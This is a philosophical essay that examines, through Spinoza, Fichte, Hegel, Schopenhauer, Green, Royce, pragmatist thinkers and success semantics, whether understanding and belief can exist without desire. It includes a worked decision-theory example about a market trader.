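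Proposition 26 states that this force aims at understanding. In so far as we are guided by reason, we strive for nothing else, and we judge things useful only if they lead to it. Spinoza argues that a thing's striving to preserve itself is its essence, and that the essence of reason is the mind in so far as it understands clearly, so reason strives to understand. He adds that we do not seek understanding for the sake of anything else. If preserving a mind consists in understanding, this is consistent with the common reading of him as an egoist, which *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism* (Steinberg, 2025) traces to the doctrine of striving.

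For Spinoza, someone guided wholly by reason would still want to understand, and would care about money or applause only as aids to understanding. This picture of a mind that is neutral apart from one desire has appealed to people who think about how to design artificial intelligence. Spinoza's proof has a gap, however, because a mind that strives only to preserve what it is might be content with the understanding it already has. To explain why it should look for more, he needs his further claim that minds also strive for what increases their power.

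### Fichte's argument from resistance

Spinoza takes it for granted that a mind has something to think about, starting with its own body. Johann Gottlieb Fichte wanted to explain how a subject comes to have an object at all. His answer, in *The Science of Knowledge* (1794-95), is that it must first strive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte* describes his system as an effort to build everything on the bare concept of subjectivity, the "pure I". This I is not a particular person. Fichte holds that it is nothing but activity, which can turn back on itself and become self-aware. His argument runs roughly as follows:

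1. The I is an activity that tends to extend without limit.
2. Something can be an object for the I only if it limits this activity.
3. Nothing is a limit *for the I* unless the I tends to go beyond it.
4. To tend beyond a limit without getting past it is to strive.
5. So nothing is an object for the I unless the I strives.

The third step is central to the argument. Fichte thinks that a check exists for the I only if the I keeps striving when it meets the check, just as a fence is an obstacle to a horse trying to reach the next field but not to a tree growing beside it. The striving must also fail, at least in part, because if it succeeded completely, nothing would be left to oppose it. The I registers this failure as a feeling, which Fichte sums up as "I can not". It then posits something outside itself to account for the feeling, and this becomes its object. Because the I is not conscious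 of positing the object, it thinks the object came from outside.

A thing can strive without representing an object. Fichte imagines an elastic ball pressed by another body. The ball pushes back and would spring out if the pressure stopped, but it is aware of none of this. The I differs because its activity can also turn back on itself, which Fichte thinks would be impossible without a striving and a limit. He concludes that the laws of theoretical thought rest on practical ones. He even takes this to refute fatalism, which he defines as the doctrine that what we will depends on how we represent the world. On his view, how we represent the world depends in turn on our impulses and will.

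Most readers will object to the first step, since few people notice in themselves any tendency to fill the infinite, but a more modest striving, such as a baby's reaching and kicking, would be enough for the rest of the argument. The third step is the better one to reject, because an expectation can go beyond a limit just as a striving can. Suppose a woman going downstairs in the dark expects one more stair, and her foot meets the floor too soon. She comes up against something that does not depend on her, though she need not have cared how many stairs there were. Her expectation also gives way as soon as she feels the floor, as a belief should, whereas a frustrated desire would tend to persist.

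Fichte could answer that she expected a stair only because she was trying to get somewhere. That may be true of her, and perhaps of all of us. But it concerns why people form expectations, and he would need another argument to show that nothing could form them without striving.

If his argument does succeed, and the striving counts as a desire, then there can be no mind without desire. But the argument doesn't show that every thought involves a desire. Someone gazing idly at the moon may have needed to strive in order to become aware of objects at all, but it does not follow that the moon is now an obstacle to anything she wants.

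### Hegel's two attitudes

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel distrusted dividing the mind into parts and then asking how they are related. In the *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences*, he complains that psychologists treat the mind's faculties as if they had come together by coincidence, so that any one of them might just as well have been missing. He adds in the third part, the *Philosophy of Mind*, that our own sense of the mind's living unity conflicts with this view.

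Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) treats thinking and willing as the theoretical and practical attitudes of a single activity. An addition to section 4, which his editor compiled from students' lecture notes, ridicules the idea that a person has thought in one pocket and will in another. On this view, when I think, I make something that confronts me my own by bringing it under a general concept, and when I will, I start with a thought of my own and give it existence in the world.

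An architect thinks theoretically when she works out which walls of a derelict chapel hold up the roof, and practically when she builds a staircase to her own design. This looks like the distinction between two directions of fit. Hegel can accept that there are two directions, but he denies that they belong to two faculties that could each exist without the other. His claim is therefore stronger than the truism that anyone who wills things also thinks, which could hold even if thinking and willing were separate activities, like breathing and digestion.

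The first half of Hegel's claim is that there is no will without thought. An animal has impulses and acts on them, but he says it has no will because it does not represent to itself what it desires. He may well be wrong about animals, but if "will" means acting on a conception of what one is doing, it requires thought.

The other half, that there is no thought without will, matters more here. Hegel's reason is that thinking is active, but this is too weak, since digestion is active too. A better version is that thinking is something we answer for. If the architect judges that a wall is holding up the roof, a colleague can ask for her reasons, much as he could if she had knocked it down. He would not ask for her reasons for digesting her lunch. On this reading, judging is more like acting than like something that merely happens in us.

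But it does not follow that judging involves desire. The architect can give her reasons for believing that the wall supports the roof while wishing that it did not. Hegel also does not mean desire by "will". Morris (2008), in *The Unity of Identity and Difference*, stresses the sections that follow, where Hegel describes the will as both indeterminate and determinate. It is indeterminate because a person can step back from any desire, and determinate because a person can also commit to something in particular. Since the will includes the capacity to step back from every desire, it can hardly be one of those desires.

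Hegel's view therefore challenges the idea that a desire-free mind is the thinking part that remains once the wanting part has gone. But it does not rule out a mind that holds itself to reasons and wants nothing. Later idealists such as T. H. Green and Josiah Royce tried to rule out such a mind by arguing that every act of understanding involves a desire or purpose.

### Schopenhauer's will-less knowing

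Arthur Schopenhauer thought that knowing could break free of willing, though only rarely and briefly, even though he also held that the intellect exists to serve the will. His "will" includes hunger, fear and the blind drive by which a plant grows, as well as deliberate choice, and he held that it is the inner nature of everything. In his view, animals have intellects because they need to find food and avoid danger. In "On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness", chapter 19 of the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1844), he compares the will to heat and the intellect to light.

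He supports this with everyday observations. The intellect gets tired, for instance, but the will does not. People doing their accounts unintentionally make more mistakes in their own favour than against it. Such facts suggest that desires bias thought, but not that thought would be impossible without them.

In sections 33 to 38 of the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), Schopenhauer describes how knowledge can escape the will. He thinks we ordinarily know things through their relations to our will. A farmer looking at an oak sees timber, or something to plough round. But sometimes a person becomes so absorbed in the tree that she forgets herself. She stops asking where it is, how it got there or what it is for, and is aware only of what it is. According to Schopenhauer, she now knows the timeless type that this oak exemplifies, which he calls a Platonic Idea. While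 this lasts, she is a pure subject of knowledge, without will or pain. He says it makes no difference whether someone in this state sees the sunset from a prison or a palace.

It is hard to see how the intellect could escape the will. A person cannot stop wanting by wanting to stop, because that is another want, and her intellect cannot free itself if its only function is to serve the will. Schopenhauer's answer is that some people have more intellect than their will needs, and the surplus is free to mirror the world. In a later chapter on genius in *The World as Will and Idea*, he describes an ordinary person as two-thirds will and one-third intellect, and a genius as the reverse.

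This answers part of the difficulty. The intellect may be able to do things that do not serve the will, since human beings can prove theorems about prime numbers that none of their remote ancestors needed. But spare capacity does not explain why the intellect ever does such things, because a capacity can go unused until someone wants to use it. The comparison with heat and light makes matters worse. A flame that loses its heat also stops giving light, which suggests that the intellect would stop working without the will.

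Schopenhauer's best reply is that something outside us, such as a sudden view of a beautiful landscape, can lift us out of the stream of willing. This is at least possible. A loud bang makes people look round whether or not they want to, and an oak in evening light might hold someone's attention in a similar way.

Schopenhauer must also limit what he means by "will-less". If will is the inner nature of everything, it is the inner nature of the brain of a person contemplating an oak, and she cannot be rid of it. He can consistently say only that her own desires are inactive while she contemplates the tree. She still has them, as a sleeping person does, and she will be hungry by evening. So she is at most an example of thinking without desire, not of a mind without desires.

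### Nietzsche's objection

Friedrich Nietzsche once admired Schopenhauer, but he came to reject even the will-less knowing that Schopenhauer had allowed. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887, third essay, section 12), he warns philosophers against the idea of a pure, will-less knower, which he compares to an eye that looks in no direction. To see anything, we have to pick it out and interpret it. Nietzsche thinks that our drives and emotions do this, and that the intellect would see nothing without them. In his view, we become more objective by bringing more emotions to bear on a thing. For example, a forester, a painter and someone who was once hurt falling from an oak might together understand the tree better than a person with no interest in it.

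Earlier in the same essay, he suggests that Schopenhauer's contemplation was not disinterested, because Schopenhauer valued it as an escape from the torment of desire. That may have been his motive, but the contemplation itself could still be free of desire. People go to bed because they want relief from tiredness, and it doesn't follow that they want anything while asleep.

The comparison with the eye is a more serious objection. The woman looking at the oak has to ignore much of what is in front of her. She attends to how its branches spread and not to the carrier bag flapping among them, and Schopenhauer has to explain why. He could say that desire first directed her attention and then stopped playing a part, as a camera on a tripod stays pointed at a tree after the photographer has walked away. So Nietzsche must show that desire is needed to keep attention on something as well as to direct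 it there.

It is hard to show that desire is at work in a brief moment of absorption in a tree. It is much more plausible for an hour's careful study, because attention wanders and something has to bring it back. That need not be a desire to use the tree. A painter who scrapes out a branch because she has got its angle wrong may have no use for the oak, but she wants to see it as it is. Schopenhauer could not accept that she still wants something while she contemplates, since he held that all willing comes from lack and therefore from suffering. But a desire to see the tree properly would explain both what she notices and why she stays, which a mere surplus of intellect does not.

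## Does every act of understanding contain a desire or purpose? Green and Royce

The painter who keeps looking at the oak wants to see it properly. T. H. Green, an Oxford philosopher who drew heavily on Kant and Hegel, thought that all understanding involves a desire like hers. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, published in 1883, the year after his death, he wrote that "in all exercise of the understanding desire is at work". The American idealist Josiah Royce went further and held that every idea is an act of will as well as of intellect. If either is right, a mind without desires could not think or understand anything.

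### Green on desire and intellect

Green opens his chapter on desire, intellect and will by criticizing how philosophers talk about them. Moral philosophers had long written as if Desire and Reason were two agents pulling a man in different directions, with Will deciding between them. Hume and other critics replied that such names stand only for groups of similar mental events. Green rejects both views and holds that a single subject does all of a person's desiring and understanding. This claim alone is uncontroversial, since one person can do many unrelated things. Green also has to show that desiring and understanding are related, and he argues that each depends on the other.

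Green starts with desire. He says "wanting food" could mean four things: the pain of hunger; an instinctive push towards food, as in a newborn baby; an impulse set off by the image of a past pleasure, as in a well-fed dog when the dinner bell rings; or wanting food as an object, which the person distinguishes from himself and from other things he could have wanted instead. Green is interested only in the last. Someone who wants to see Athens has a visit in mind, knows that it hasn't happened, and makes some effort, however feeble, to bring it about. He must therefore understand that his idea differs from the facts and that something has to change before they match. On this narrow definition, it is hard to deny that desire involves understanding, but the argument doesn't cover the baby or the dog, which also want things in the broad sense.

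Green then argues that there is no understanding without desire. He says that thinking begins when a fact strikes us as alien, and would end only when we had connected the fact with everything else we know. Suppose a botanist finds an alpine flower growing on a beach. It does not fit what he knows about plants, and this bothers him, so he starts testing the soil. He does not yet know what the explanation is, but Green holds that a vague forecast of it is enough to motivate the search. The idea that the flower *can* be explained moves the botanist, much as the idea of being loved in return moves a lover.

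On Green's account, desire and thought are both attempts to close a gap that a person finds between himself and the world. In desire he tries to make his idea real, while in thought he tries to make the facts intelligible to himself. These are recognisably the two directions of fit, except that Green finds an effort in both. Section 102 of the book had already treated speculative thought and will as two forms of a single reaction of the self.

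In section 130 Green calls thinking and wanting "equally primitive" and says that we cannot derive either from the other. They also have different objects. The desire in a process of thinking, according to Green, is a desire to complete that process. A scholar who longs to settle a question in philology may have no wish to control his tongue or to promote sobriety among his neighbours, and a good man may be stupid. So the desire Green finds in all thought is epistemic. This is almost entirely compatible with independence, because two people who want to understand the same thing could still differ in everything else they want.

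Green also discusses a man who thinks about paying a debt. If the man wills to pay it, Green says, his thought and his desire are one act under two descriptions. But the possibility of paying might merely cross his mind, along with a picture of his creditor's face, and Green says that such passing ideas hardly amount to thought. This weakens his argument more than he seems to notice, because if something counts as thinking only when it is directed at an end, all thinking has an end by definition. Yet the idle picture still represents the creditor, and it could be wrong about how he looks.

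Green partly concedes the point elsewhere. He says that an artist's idea of the finished work is already a desire to make it, but he allows that a mathematician might think of a problem without yet wanting to solve it.

### Hearing what one did not want to hear

Green himself raises the most difficult case for his view, which is understanding a sentence in a familiar language. This understanding takes no time, and nobody notices making an effort. Green says that it still requires attention, since otherwise we could not call the act our own, and that paying attention implies a desire for the result.

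Green wrote that no man learns to know anything without desiring to know it, but people can learn things they are trying not to know. A man might record a football match to watch in the evening and avoid the score all day, then hear a passenger on the bus home tell a friend that it finished three-nil, and understand at once.

Green could say that the man has a general desire to follow what people around him are saying, and that this desire was stronger than his wish not to hear the score. But this fits badly with Green's account of desire. He distinguishes impulses that merely act on a man from a desire the man identifies himself with. Someone who hates a rival may hesitate between injuring him and treating him fairly. Green says such a man does not yet desire either, at least in the sense that matters for action. He desires one of them only when he makes it his own object, and this differs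 in kind, not just in strength, from the impulses he felt before. By that test, the man on the bus desired not to hear the score, and whatever made him take it in was only an influence on him.

The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought this use of "desire" inconvenient and the psychology behind it largely mistaken. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he says that he would call Green's "desire" an act of will. People will some things they do not desire at all, as when a patient having a tooth out accepts the pain she knows will come with it. Impulses can also move people who refuse to identify with them. A magistrate may try to put aside his dislike of a defendant, but if he then passes a harsh sentence, we can't rule out that the dislike influenced him.

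Sidgwick was writing about ethics, but his complaint also applies to the intellect. If "desire" means that the self directs itself towards something, Green's thesis says that we understand things on purpose, which is true of the botanist but not of the man on the bus. If "desire" includes every impulse that acts on us, perhaps the man on the bus did have some impulse to make sense of speech. Green needs this broad sense for his conclusion to cover every act of understanding. But his argument would not show that such an impulse was at work, because it uses the narrow sense and is about what a self-conscious subject is trying to do.

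### Royce on what makes an idea about something

Royce's argument concerns what makes a thought about one thing rather than another, and it doesn't depend on whether understanding takes effort. He presented it in lectures at Aberdeen, which he published as *The World and the Individual* (1899-1901).

In the opening lecture, *The Religious Problems and the Theory of Being*, Royce defines an idea as any conscious state that seems to the person who has it to be at least the partial fulfilment of a purpose. A colour that someone merely sees is not yet an idea, but a tune is an idea while she is humming it, because humming it is part of what she wanted. Royce calls the purpose, so far as the state fulfils it, the idea's *internal meaning*. Its *external meaning* is its reference to something beyond itself, as when the tune is one that Beethoven wrote. Royce thinks that external meaning depends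 on internal meaning, whereas most people would say that external meaning comes first and that an idea is a kind of picture.

One of Royce's examples is a man counting ships from the shore. Suppose that a harbour clerk counts nine. Royce asks what made this collection of ships the one she had to count correctly. She may mean to count every vessel at anchor, including the tug, or only those that owe harbour dues. Her purpose settles which ships belong in the count, and nothing in the water does. If she is counting the ships that owe dues, nobody can correct her by pointing to a tug that owes none.

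The clerk's purpose also determines how her idea must match its object. She needs one number for each ship and can take the ships in any order. If she were painting the harbour, the colour of the hulls would matter more than the total. Her idea doesn't have to resemble the ships, and the number nine does not look like nine ships. In *The Internal and External Meaning of Ideas*, Royce observes that a true idea of a dog need not bark, and that the entries in a ledger look nothing like the sales they record. He compares asking which of two ideas is truer, without any purpose in view, to asking whether a razor or a hammer is the better tool.

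He also argues that neither causation nor resemblance determines what an idea is about. People can think about next year's eclipse, which has not caused their thoughts, and about the binomial theorem, which does not act on mathematicians' minds. A woman's memory of a rough crossing may resemble her sister's crossing as closely as her own, but she remembers her own. Whatever relation a critic proposes, Royce asks whether the thinker meant her idea to have that relation to its object. If she did not, he sees no reason why it should determine what she is thinking of.

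Purposes cannot support this last step, because they are also about things. The clerk can intend to count the ships only if she already has them in mind, so her intention cannot be what first brought them to mind. Royce might answer that the purpose and the idea are a single state, so neither comes first. But then calling the state a purpose does not explain how it comes to be about ships. His examples do show that purposes determine which of the visible ships count, and by what standard.

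Some thoughts also seem to have an object without any purpose to select it. A man with a song stuck in his head would like to be rid of it. He may notice that his version has a wrong note in the third line, and the note can be wrong only because his version is a version of that song. Royce could reply that the song becomes an idea when the man compares it with the original, but the fact that the note was wrong before he noticed counts against this reply.

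### How can a purpose be wrong about its own object?

Royce saw that his theory makes error look impossible. If the purpose in an idea determines both its object and the standard it has to meet, it is hard to see how the idea could fail, since nobody sets out to be mistaken. But people certainly make errors, and Royce offers a proof that they do. Most people believe they can be mistaken, and if they could not be, that belief would itself be a mistake.

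The obvious solution is that our purposes determine which questions we ask, but not which answers are true. The clerk decides to count the ships that owe dues, but she does not decide that there are ten, including one hidden behind a larger ship. This solution is not enough for Royce, because he denies that anything is wholly independent of ideas. In 1885 he had argued that truth and error make sense only if there is an infinite mind that takes in every truth and every possible error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce Collection* traces this argument to an insight he had in January 1883.

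In the Aberdeen lectures, Royce says that the object of an idea is the thinker's own will in a more definite form. He compares inquiry to a young man's efforts to find out what he wants to do with his life. After several false starts, the young man finds his vocation and discovers what he had wanted all along. Similarly, a mathematician's definitions commit her to results that she has not yet seen and may guess wrongly. For Royce, an error is an attempt to express a purpose that the object expresses better.

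This account fits the young man's case better than that of the ships. The clerk wanted to know how many ships there were, and an answer of eleven would have satisfied her as well as ten. Royce replies that she chose to let experience settle the question and cannot change the rules of her own game while she is playing it. But two people who toss a coin to settle a dispute have also chosen to accept the result, and their choice does not determine how the coin lands.

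In *Some Logical Aspects of Purpose* (1903), A. W. Moore, a pragmatist colleague of John Dewey's at Chicago, objects that Royce uses "purpose" in several ways. Moore points out that Royce sometimes treats an idea as the purpose itself, like a plan to sing a tune, and sometimes as the purpose's partial fulfilment, like the singing. When Royce discusses truth, he gives the idea the further purpose of corresponding to its own complete expression in an absolute system of ideas. Moore replies that a plan is not its own fulfilment, since people who are cold and hungry get little satisfaction from more definite ideas of food and shelter.

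Moore then turns to Royce's definition of error. Royce holds that no human idea fully expresses its purpose, so for every human idea there is an object that would express its purpose better. By his definition, every human idea is therefore an error, and a clerk who correctly says "ten" is in error just as one who says "nine" is. Royce could answer that "ten" is true because it corresponds to its object "in its own measure, and on its own plan". But Moore argues that we can only find out what the plan was by going back to the particular task, and then the absolute system adds nothing. Royce also claims that counting to three leaves the purpose of counting unfulfilled because there are always more numbers. Moore gives a similar reply, that someone who only wanted to count to three has done what she wanted.

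Moore is right about this, but his own test of truth has a similar problem with the ships. He thinks an idea is true if it leads to activity that resolves the difficulty it arose from, so that we can stop, satisfied. The clerk who counted nine ships may well go home satisfied, even though she missed one. A pragmatist can say that the mistake will cause trouble when someone adds up the dues. Perhaps it will, but her count is wrong whether or not anyone finds out.

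### From the aim of inquiry to the nature of understanding

Green and Royce rely on a common argument that does not require an absolute mind. People inquire in order to understand, and anyone who does something to reach an end wants that end, so understanding seems to contain desire. Inquiry does involve desire, but it doesn't follow that the resulting understanding does. A woman looking for her keys wants to know where they are, and without that desire she would not have found out that they are in her coat. But her knowledge that they are there is not a desire for anything.

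Green cannot easily deny this, because he says that a desire ends when its object becomes real. If she wanted to know where the keys were, her desire ended as soon as she knew.

An idealist's best reply is that understanding is never finished in this way. Green says that thought is always approaching an end it never reaches, because understanding a fact completely would mean seeing how it is connected with all the others. On this view the keys are a poor example, since knowing where they are hardly counts as understanding. A better example is a historian who understands why war broke out in 1914. She has to keep in mind the alliances, the railway timetables and the personalities, see how each affected the others, and revise her account when a new document turns up. If she stopped doing this, she could only repeat some sentences about the war. If so, her understanding is something she keeps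 doing rather than something she has, and the desire that drives it must last as long as it does.

This is a fair description of her while she is at her desk, but being able to revise a picture is different from wanting to. She might retire, lose all interest in 1914, and still explain the war well to a grandchild who asked. She would want to please the child, but that desire was not what made her understand the war. Nor does her incomplete understanding imply that she wants to complete it. Most people who know roughly how a fridge works know there is more to learn and have no interest in learning it.

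### Velleman on the aim of belief

The argument would be stronger if it located the aim in the belief itself rather than in the inquiry that led to it. J. David Velleman, though not an idealist, makes a claim of this kind in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000). He asks how believing something differs from imagining it or assuming it for the sake of argument, since all three involve treating a proposition as true in some way. He answers that believing something is accepting it with the aim of accepting what is true. A mathematician who assumes that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction makes no mistake, but she would if she believed it. The aim is constitutive, meaning that nothing without it would be a belief. Velleman does not think that moving people to act is what distinguishes belief, because a child who imagines that he is an elephant may behave like one.

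If this aim is a desire, every belief involves one, including the belief that the keys are in the coat, and this closes the gap in Green's argument. But Velleman does not require it to be a desire. A person can aim at the truth deliberately, as when she weighs the evidence before making up her mind. Velleman thinks that a part of her mind can also form, revise and drop beliefs in response to evidence without her intending anything, because natural selection or training has given it that function.

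This fits the man on the bus well. Whatever he wanted, his belief about the score depended on what he heard, and it would have changed if the passenger had corrected himself. The belief aimed at the truth in Velleman's sense, even though the man was trying not to learn the score. That aim can be a function of the belief without being a desire, just as a heart has a function without wanting anything.

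Some philosophers doubt that this is really an aim. David Owens argues in "Does Belief Have an Aim?" (2003) that people weigh their aims against one another but don't weigh the supposed aim of belief in this way. A quiz contestant wants her guess to be correct, but she also wants to beat the clock, so she may settle for a hunch. She cannot decide to *believe* the hunch in order to save time. If Owens is right, Velleman should not call this an aim, and it is even harder to treat it as a desire, since we weigh desires against each other all the time. Belief would still have a standard that makes false beliefs incorrect, but a standard can apply to someone who has no wish to meet it, as the rules of spelling apply to a child who does not care about them.

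So a belief can be judged by whether it is true without containing a desire for truth. But this does little to explain why anyone inquires. A mind could avoid false beliefs by having hardly any beliefs, and the standard of truth does not determine which questions are worth asking. The woman whose household accounts did not balance could have left them in a drawer without believing anything false. The desire to know that Green describes, or some other desire that knowing would serve, best explains why she spent an evening on them.

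## Is a belief more than a readiness to act?

In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), the Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain argued that belief has no meaning except in relation to action, and that to believe something is to be prepared to act on it. If a skater says the ice will hold but refuses to step onto it, Bain would doubt that she believes what she says.

She might have other reasons for refusing, though, such as disliking skating or having promised her father to keep off the lake. Her readiness to act shows what she believes only if we know what she wants. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, took up Bain's idea in the 1870s. He held that a belief is a kind of habit, which settles how we will act when the occasion arises but does not make us act at once. In a manuscript of about 1907, he brought in what a person wants by defining a habit as a readiness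 to act in a certain way in given circumstances and from a given motive. The skater's belief would then be her habit of walking onto ice like this when she wants to get across.

William James, Peirce's fellow pragmatist, compared the whole mind to a reflex in "Reflex Action and Theism" (1881). A reflex starts with a sensation and ends with a movement, and James placed thinking in between. A man sees a dark cloud, thinks of rain and brings in the washing. James held that thinking exists only for the sake of action. But even if he was right, the thought of rain could still be a neutral report that the man uses, as it seemed to be for the cyclist and the kayaker.

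### Dewey's circuit

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), John Dewey argues that it is a mistake to divide seeing and acting into separate stages. He takes an example from James, in which a child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns her fingers and pulls back. On the usual analysis, the light is a stimulus that produces the reaching, and the burn is a second stimulus that produces the pulling back. Dewey replies that the process starts with the child *looking*. She moves her head and eyes, which helps determine what she sees. She has to keep her eyes on the candle to steer her hand, so her seeing is now part of her reaching. The burn completes this act, and the next time she sees a candle, she sees something that hurts to touch. Dewey therefore calls the process a circuit.

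He makes the same point about a sudden noise, which is a different experience for someone reading a book, someone hunting and someone keeping watch alone at night.

Dewey also explains how a person comes to notice a sensation as a sensation. If reaching for bright things has sometimes given the child a toy, sometimes food and sometimes a burn, she hesitates and looks harder at the light. For her, "What kind of light is this?" and "Should I reach for it?" are the same question. On this view, we describe the world when we are unsure how to go on acting.

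Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that cognitive scientists still often use Dewey's article on the reflex arc. Dewey makes a good case that perceiving is an activity and depends on what else we are doing. But a child can use what she has learnt for purposes she didn't have when she learnt it. Once she knows that flames burn, she can keep her hand away from one, and years later she can use one to destroy a letter. A belief that serves such different purposes can't be a readiness for any one of them.

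### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way round this, at least for simple beliefs, in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. He imagines a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. We might say it believes that the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that this belief is just the chicken's behaviour, and that it is about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. Ramsey says he got his pragmatism from Bertrand Russell, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* traces the paper's first inspiration to his reading of Peirce.

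"Useful" has to mean useful *for* something. If the chicken's interest is in staying alive, avoiding the caterpillars is useful when they are poisonous. If it only wants to avoid a nasty taste, avoiding them is useful when they taste nasty, whether or not they are poisonous. So we can't say what the chicken believes until we know what it wants or needs.

Ramsey did not offer this as an account of beliefs that people put into words. In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs, in a theory that philosophers call *success semantics*. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's principle, which amounts to this:

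*A belief has the content that p if p is the condition that would guarantee that the action it causes, together with any given desire, fulfils that desire.*

Suppose a man on an island believes that the last ferry leaves at six. If he wants to go home, he will be on the quay at ten to six. If he would love an excuse to stay the night, he will linger over dinner until seven. These actions have almost nothing in common, but each of them will get him what he wants if the last ferry leaves at six. That condition is therefore the content of his belief. (Strictly, p must be the weakest condition that does this, or "the last ferry leaves at six and today is Tuesday" would qualify too.)

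David Papineau, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), explains why it makes sense to look to successful action for an account of content. The man's desire and belief explain why he went to the quay, whether or not the belief was true. To explain why he got home, we have to add that it was true. How the belief represents the world therefore matters to explaining his success in a way that it doesn't matter to explaining his action.

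Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, a person who desires that p is inclined to do things that would probably bring p about if her beliefs were true. A person who believes that p is inclined to do things that would probably get her what she wants if p and her other beliefs were true.

These theories all reject use-free content, since they hold that what a belief is about depends partly on how it would help to satisfy desires. But they are compatible with inertness. The man's belief about the ferry won't lead him to the quay unless he wants to go home, and Ramsey says that a belief may lead to no action except in particular circumstances. The theories also fit well with independence, since they hold that a belief gets its content from its ability to combine with many different desires.

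Taken literally, Stalnaker's definition implies that a creature with no desires believes everything, because whatever it does leaves no desire unsatisfied. Whyte's principle does better, because it concerns what a belief *would* do in combination with a desire. Someone who lost all her desires overnight might keep her belief about the ferry, provided there is some fact about how her beliefs would combine with desires if she had them. That is easy to accept for someone who wanted things yesterday, but much harder for a creature that has never been able to want anything.

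### One pattern of choice, two descriptions

It may be acceptable to define belief by desire and desire by belief, even though this looks circular, since we can hardly explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers. But the two definitions together are too weak to determine what someone believes and wants. Papineau compares them to a single equation with two unknowns. Suppose a man wants tea, believes the left-hand tin contains tea, and opens it. We could instead say that he wants coffee and believes the tin contains coffee. On either description, he will get what he wants if his belief is true. If we swap tea and coffee in all his beliefs and desires, nothing in the two definitions counts against the new description.

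The same problem arises for how strongly people believe and desire things. In decision theory, we work out the expected value of an option by multiplying its value in each possible state of the world by the person's credence in that state and adding up the results. Imagine a market trader who is packing her van the night before. She can take umbrellas, sunhats or a mixture. Here are two descriptions of her:

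- Her credence in rain is 1/2, but whatever happens to her on a wet day matters twice as much to her as it would on a dry one.
- Her credence in rain is 2/3, and wet and dry days matter equally.

| What she packs | Value if wet | Value if dry | Credence 1/2, wet days doubled | Credence 2/3, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.33 |
| Umbrellas | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Sunhats | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 |

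On both descriptions, she prefers the mixture to umbrellas and umbrellas to sunhats. This doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. If an option has value w in the wet and d in the dry, the two calculations are:

1/2 × 2w + 1/2 × d = w + d/2

2/3 × w + 1/3 × d = 2/3 × (w + d/2)

The second total is always two-thirds of the first, so the two descriptions rank every possible option the same way. If belief and desire are only dispositions to choose, there is no fact about which description is true. But there seems to be a real difference between a pessimist about the weather and someone who finds wet days hard.

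The simplest way to choose between the descriptions is to require that a given outcome be worth the same to her whatever the weather. Leonard Savage in effect did this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic attempt to derive people's credences from their preferences. The requirement yields a credence of 2/3, but only by ruling out the first description in advance, even though things do matter more to people on some days than on others.

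A more promising account considers what causes a belief as well as what the belief does. Stalnaker adds the constraint that a belief that p is a state we would be in, under the best conditions, only if p were true, and because it was true. This rules out the claim that the man believes there is coffee, because tea caused his state.

It is harder to apply to the trader. We can't learn her credence by watching how she responds to new evidence. Say her barometer falls, and that this is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. On the first description, her odds on rain rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and doubling the stakes gives rain six times the weight of dry weather in her choices. On the second, her odds rise from 2:1 to 6:1, which gives rain the same weight. To choose between the descriptions, we also need a view about what her evidence supports. If all she knows is that half the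 days at this time of year are wet, 1/2 is the more reasonable credence. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis similarly says we should, as far as possible, attribute to people the beliefs and desires that someone with their history ought to have. That seems right as a policy, but people are sometimes gloomier about the weather than their evidence supports, and the policy will misdescribe them.

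Whyte tries instead to identify some desires without mentioning beliefs. He suggests that a basic desire is for whatever would both make it go away and encourage the person to do the same thing next time. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out that a glass of sour milk can end someone's desire for food without making her want to repeat the experience. Once we know a person's basic desires, we can work out her beliefs from her actions, and then use those beliefs to identify her other desires.

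This also helps with the tea drinker, who will presumably go back to the left-hand tin tomorrow. But a woman who wants real cherries might be just as content with imitation ones if she can't taste the difference. Whyte can say that the imitations would not satisfy her if her senses were sharper. But nobody's senses could detect every difference, and to say which differences matter, we have to know what she wants. It may be better to start with desires for sensations, such as a taste of cherry, because nothing can taste exactly like cherry to her without giving her that taste. Papineau's own solution is that a desire is for the result that natural selection or learning favoured it for producing.

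The trader's feelings might help too. If wet days matter twice as much to her, good news on a wet day should please her more. Her choices once it is raining won't reveal this, because the value of every outcome has doubled. All of these proposals appeal to something beyond her readiness to act, whether the causes of her beliefs, what her evidence supports, how she learns or how she feels. I think this is the main reason for denying that belief is only a readiness to act.

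### When true beliefs are not enough

Whyte's principle that truth guarantees success seems to be false. In one of Nanay's examples, someone correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. He fails to get the cookies even though all the beliefs he acts on are true.

Whyte replies that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and in this case that belief is false. Nanay answers that people can act without believing this. They need only lack the belief that there is an obstacle, or think that the attempt has a chance, and neither guarantees success. Nanay adds that if we instead *define* the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, the principle is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about the cookies.

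Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggest that the belief is implicit. Someone who drinks from a flask is in a position to know that it had no hole, even if she never thought about one. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, objects that she is in this position only because she managed to drink. When the flask does have a hole and she stays thirsty, her failure gives her no reason to believe that it had none, yet this is the case in which Whyte needs her to have that false belief.

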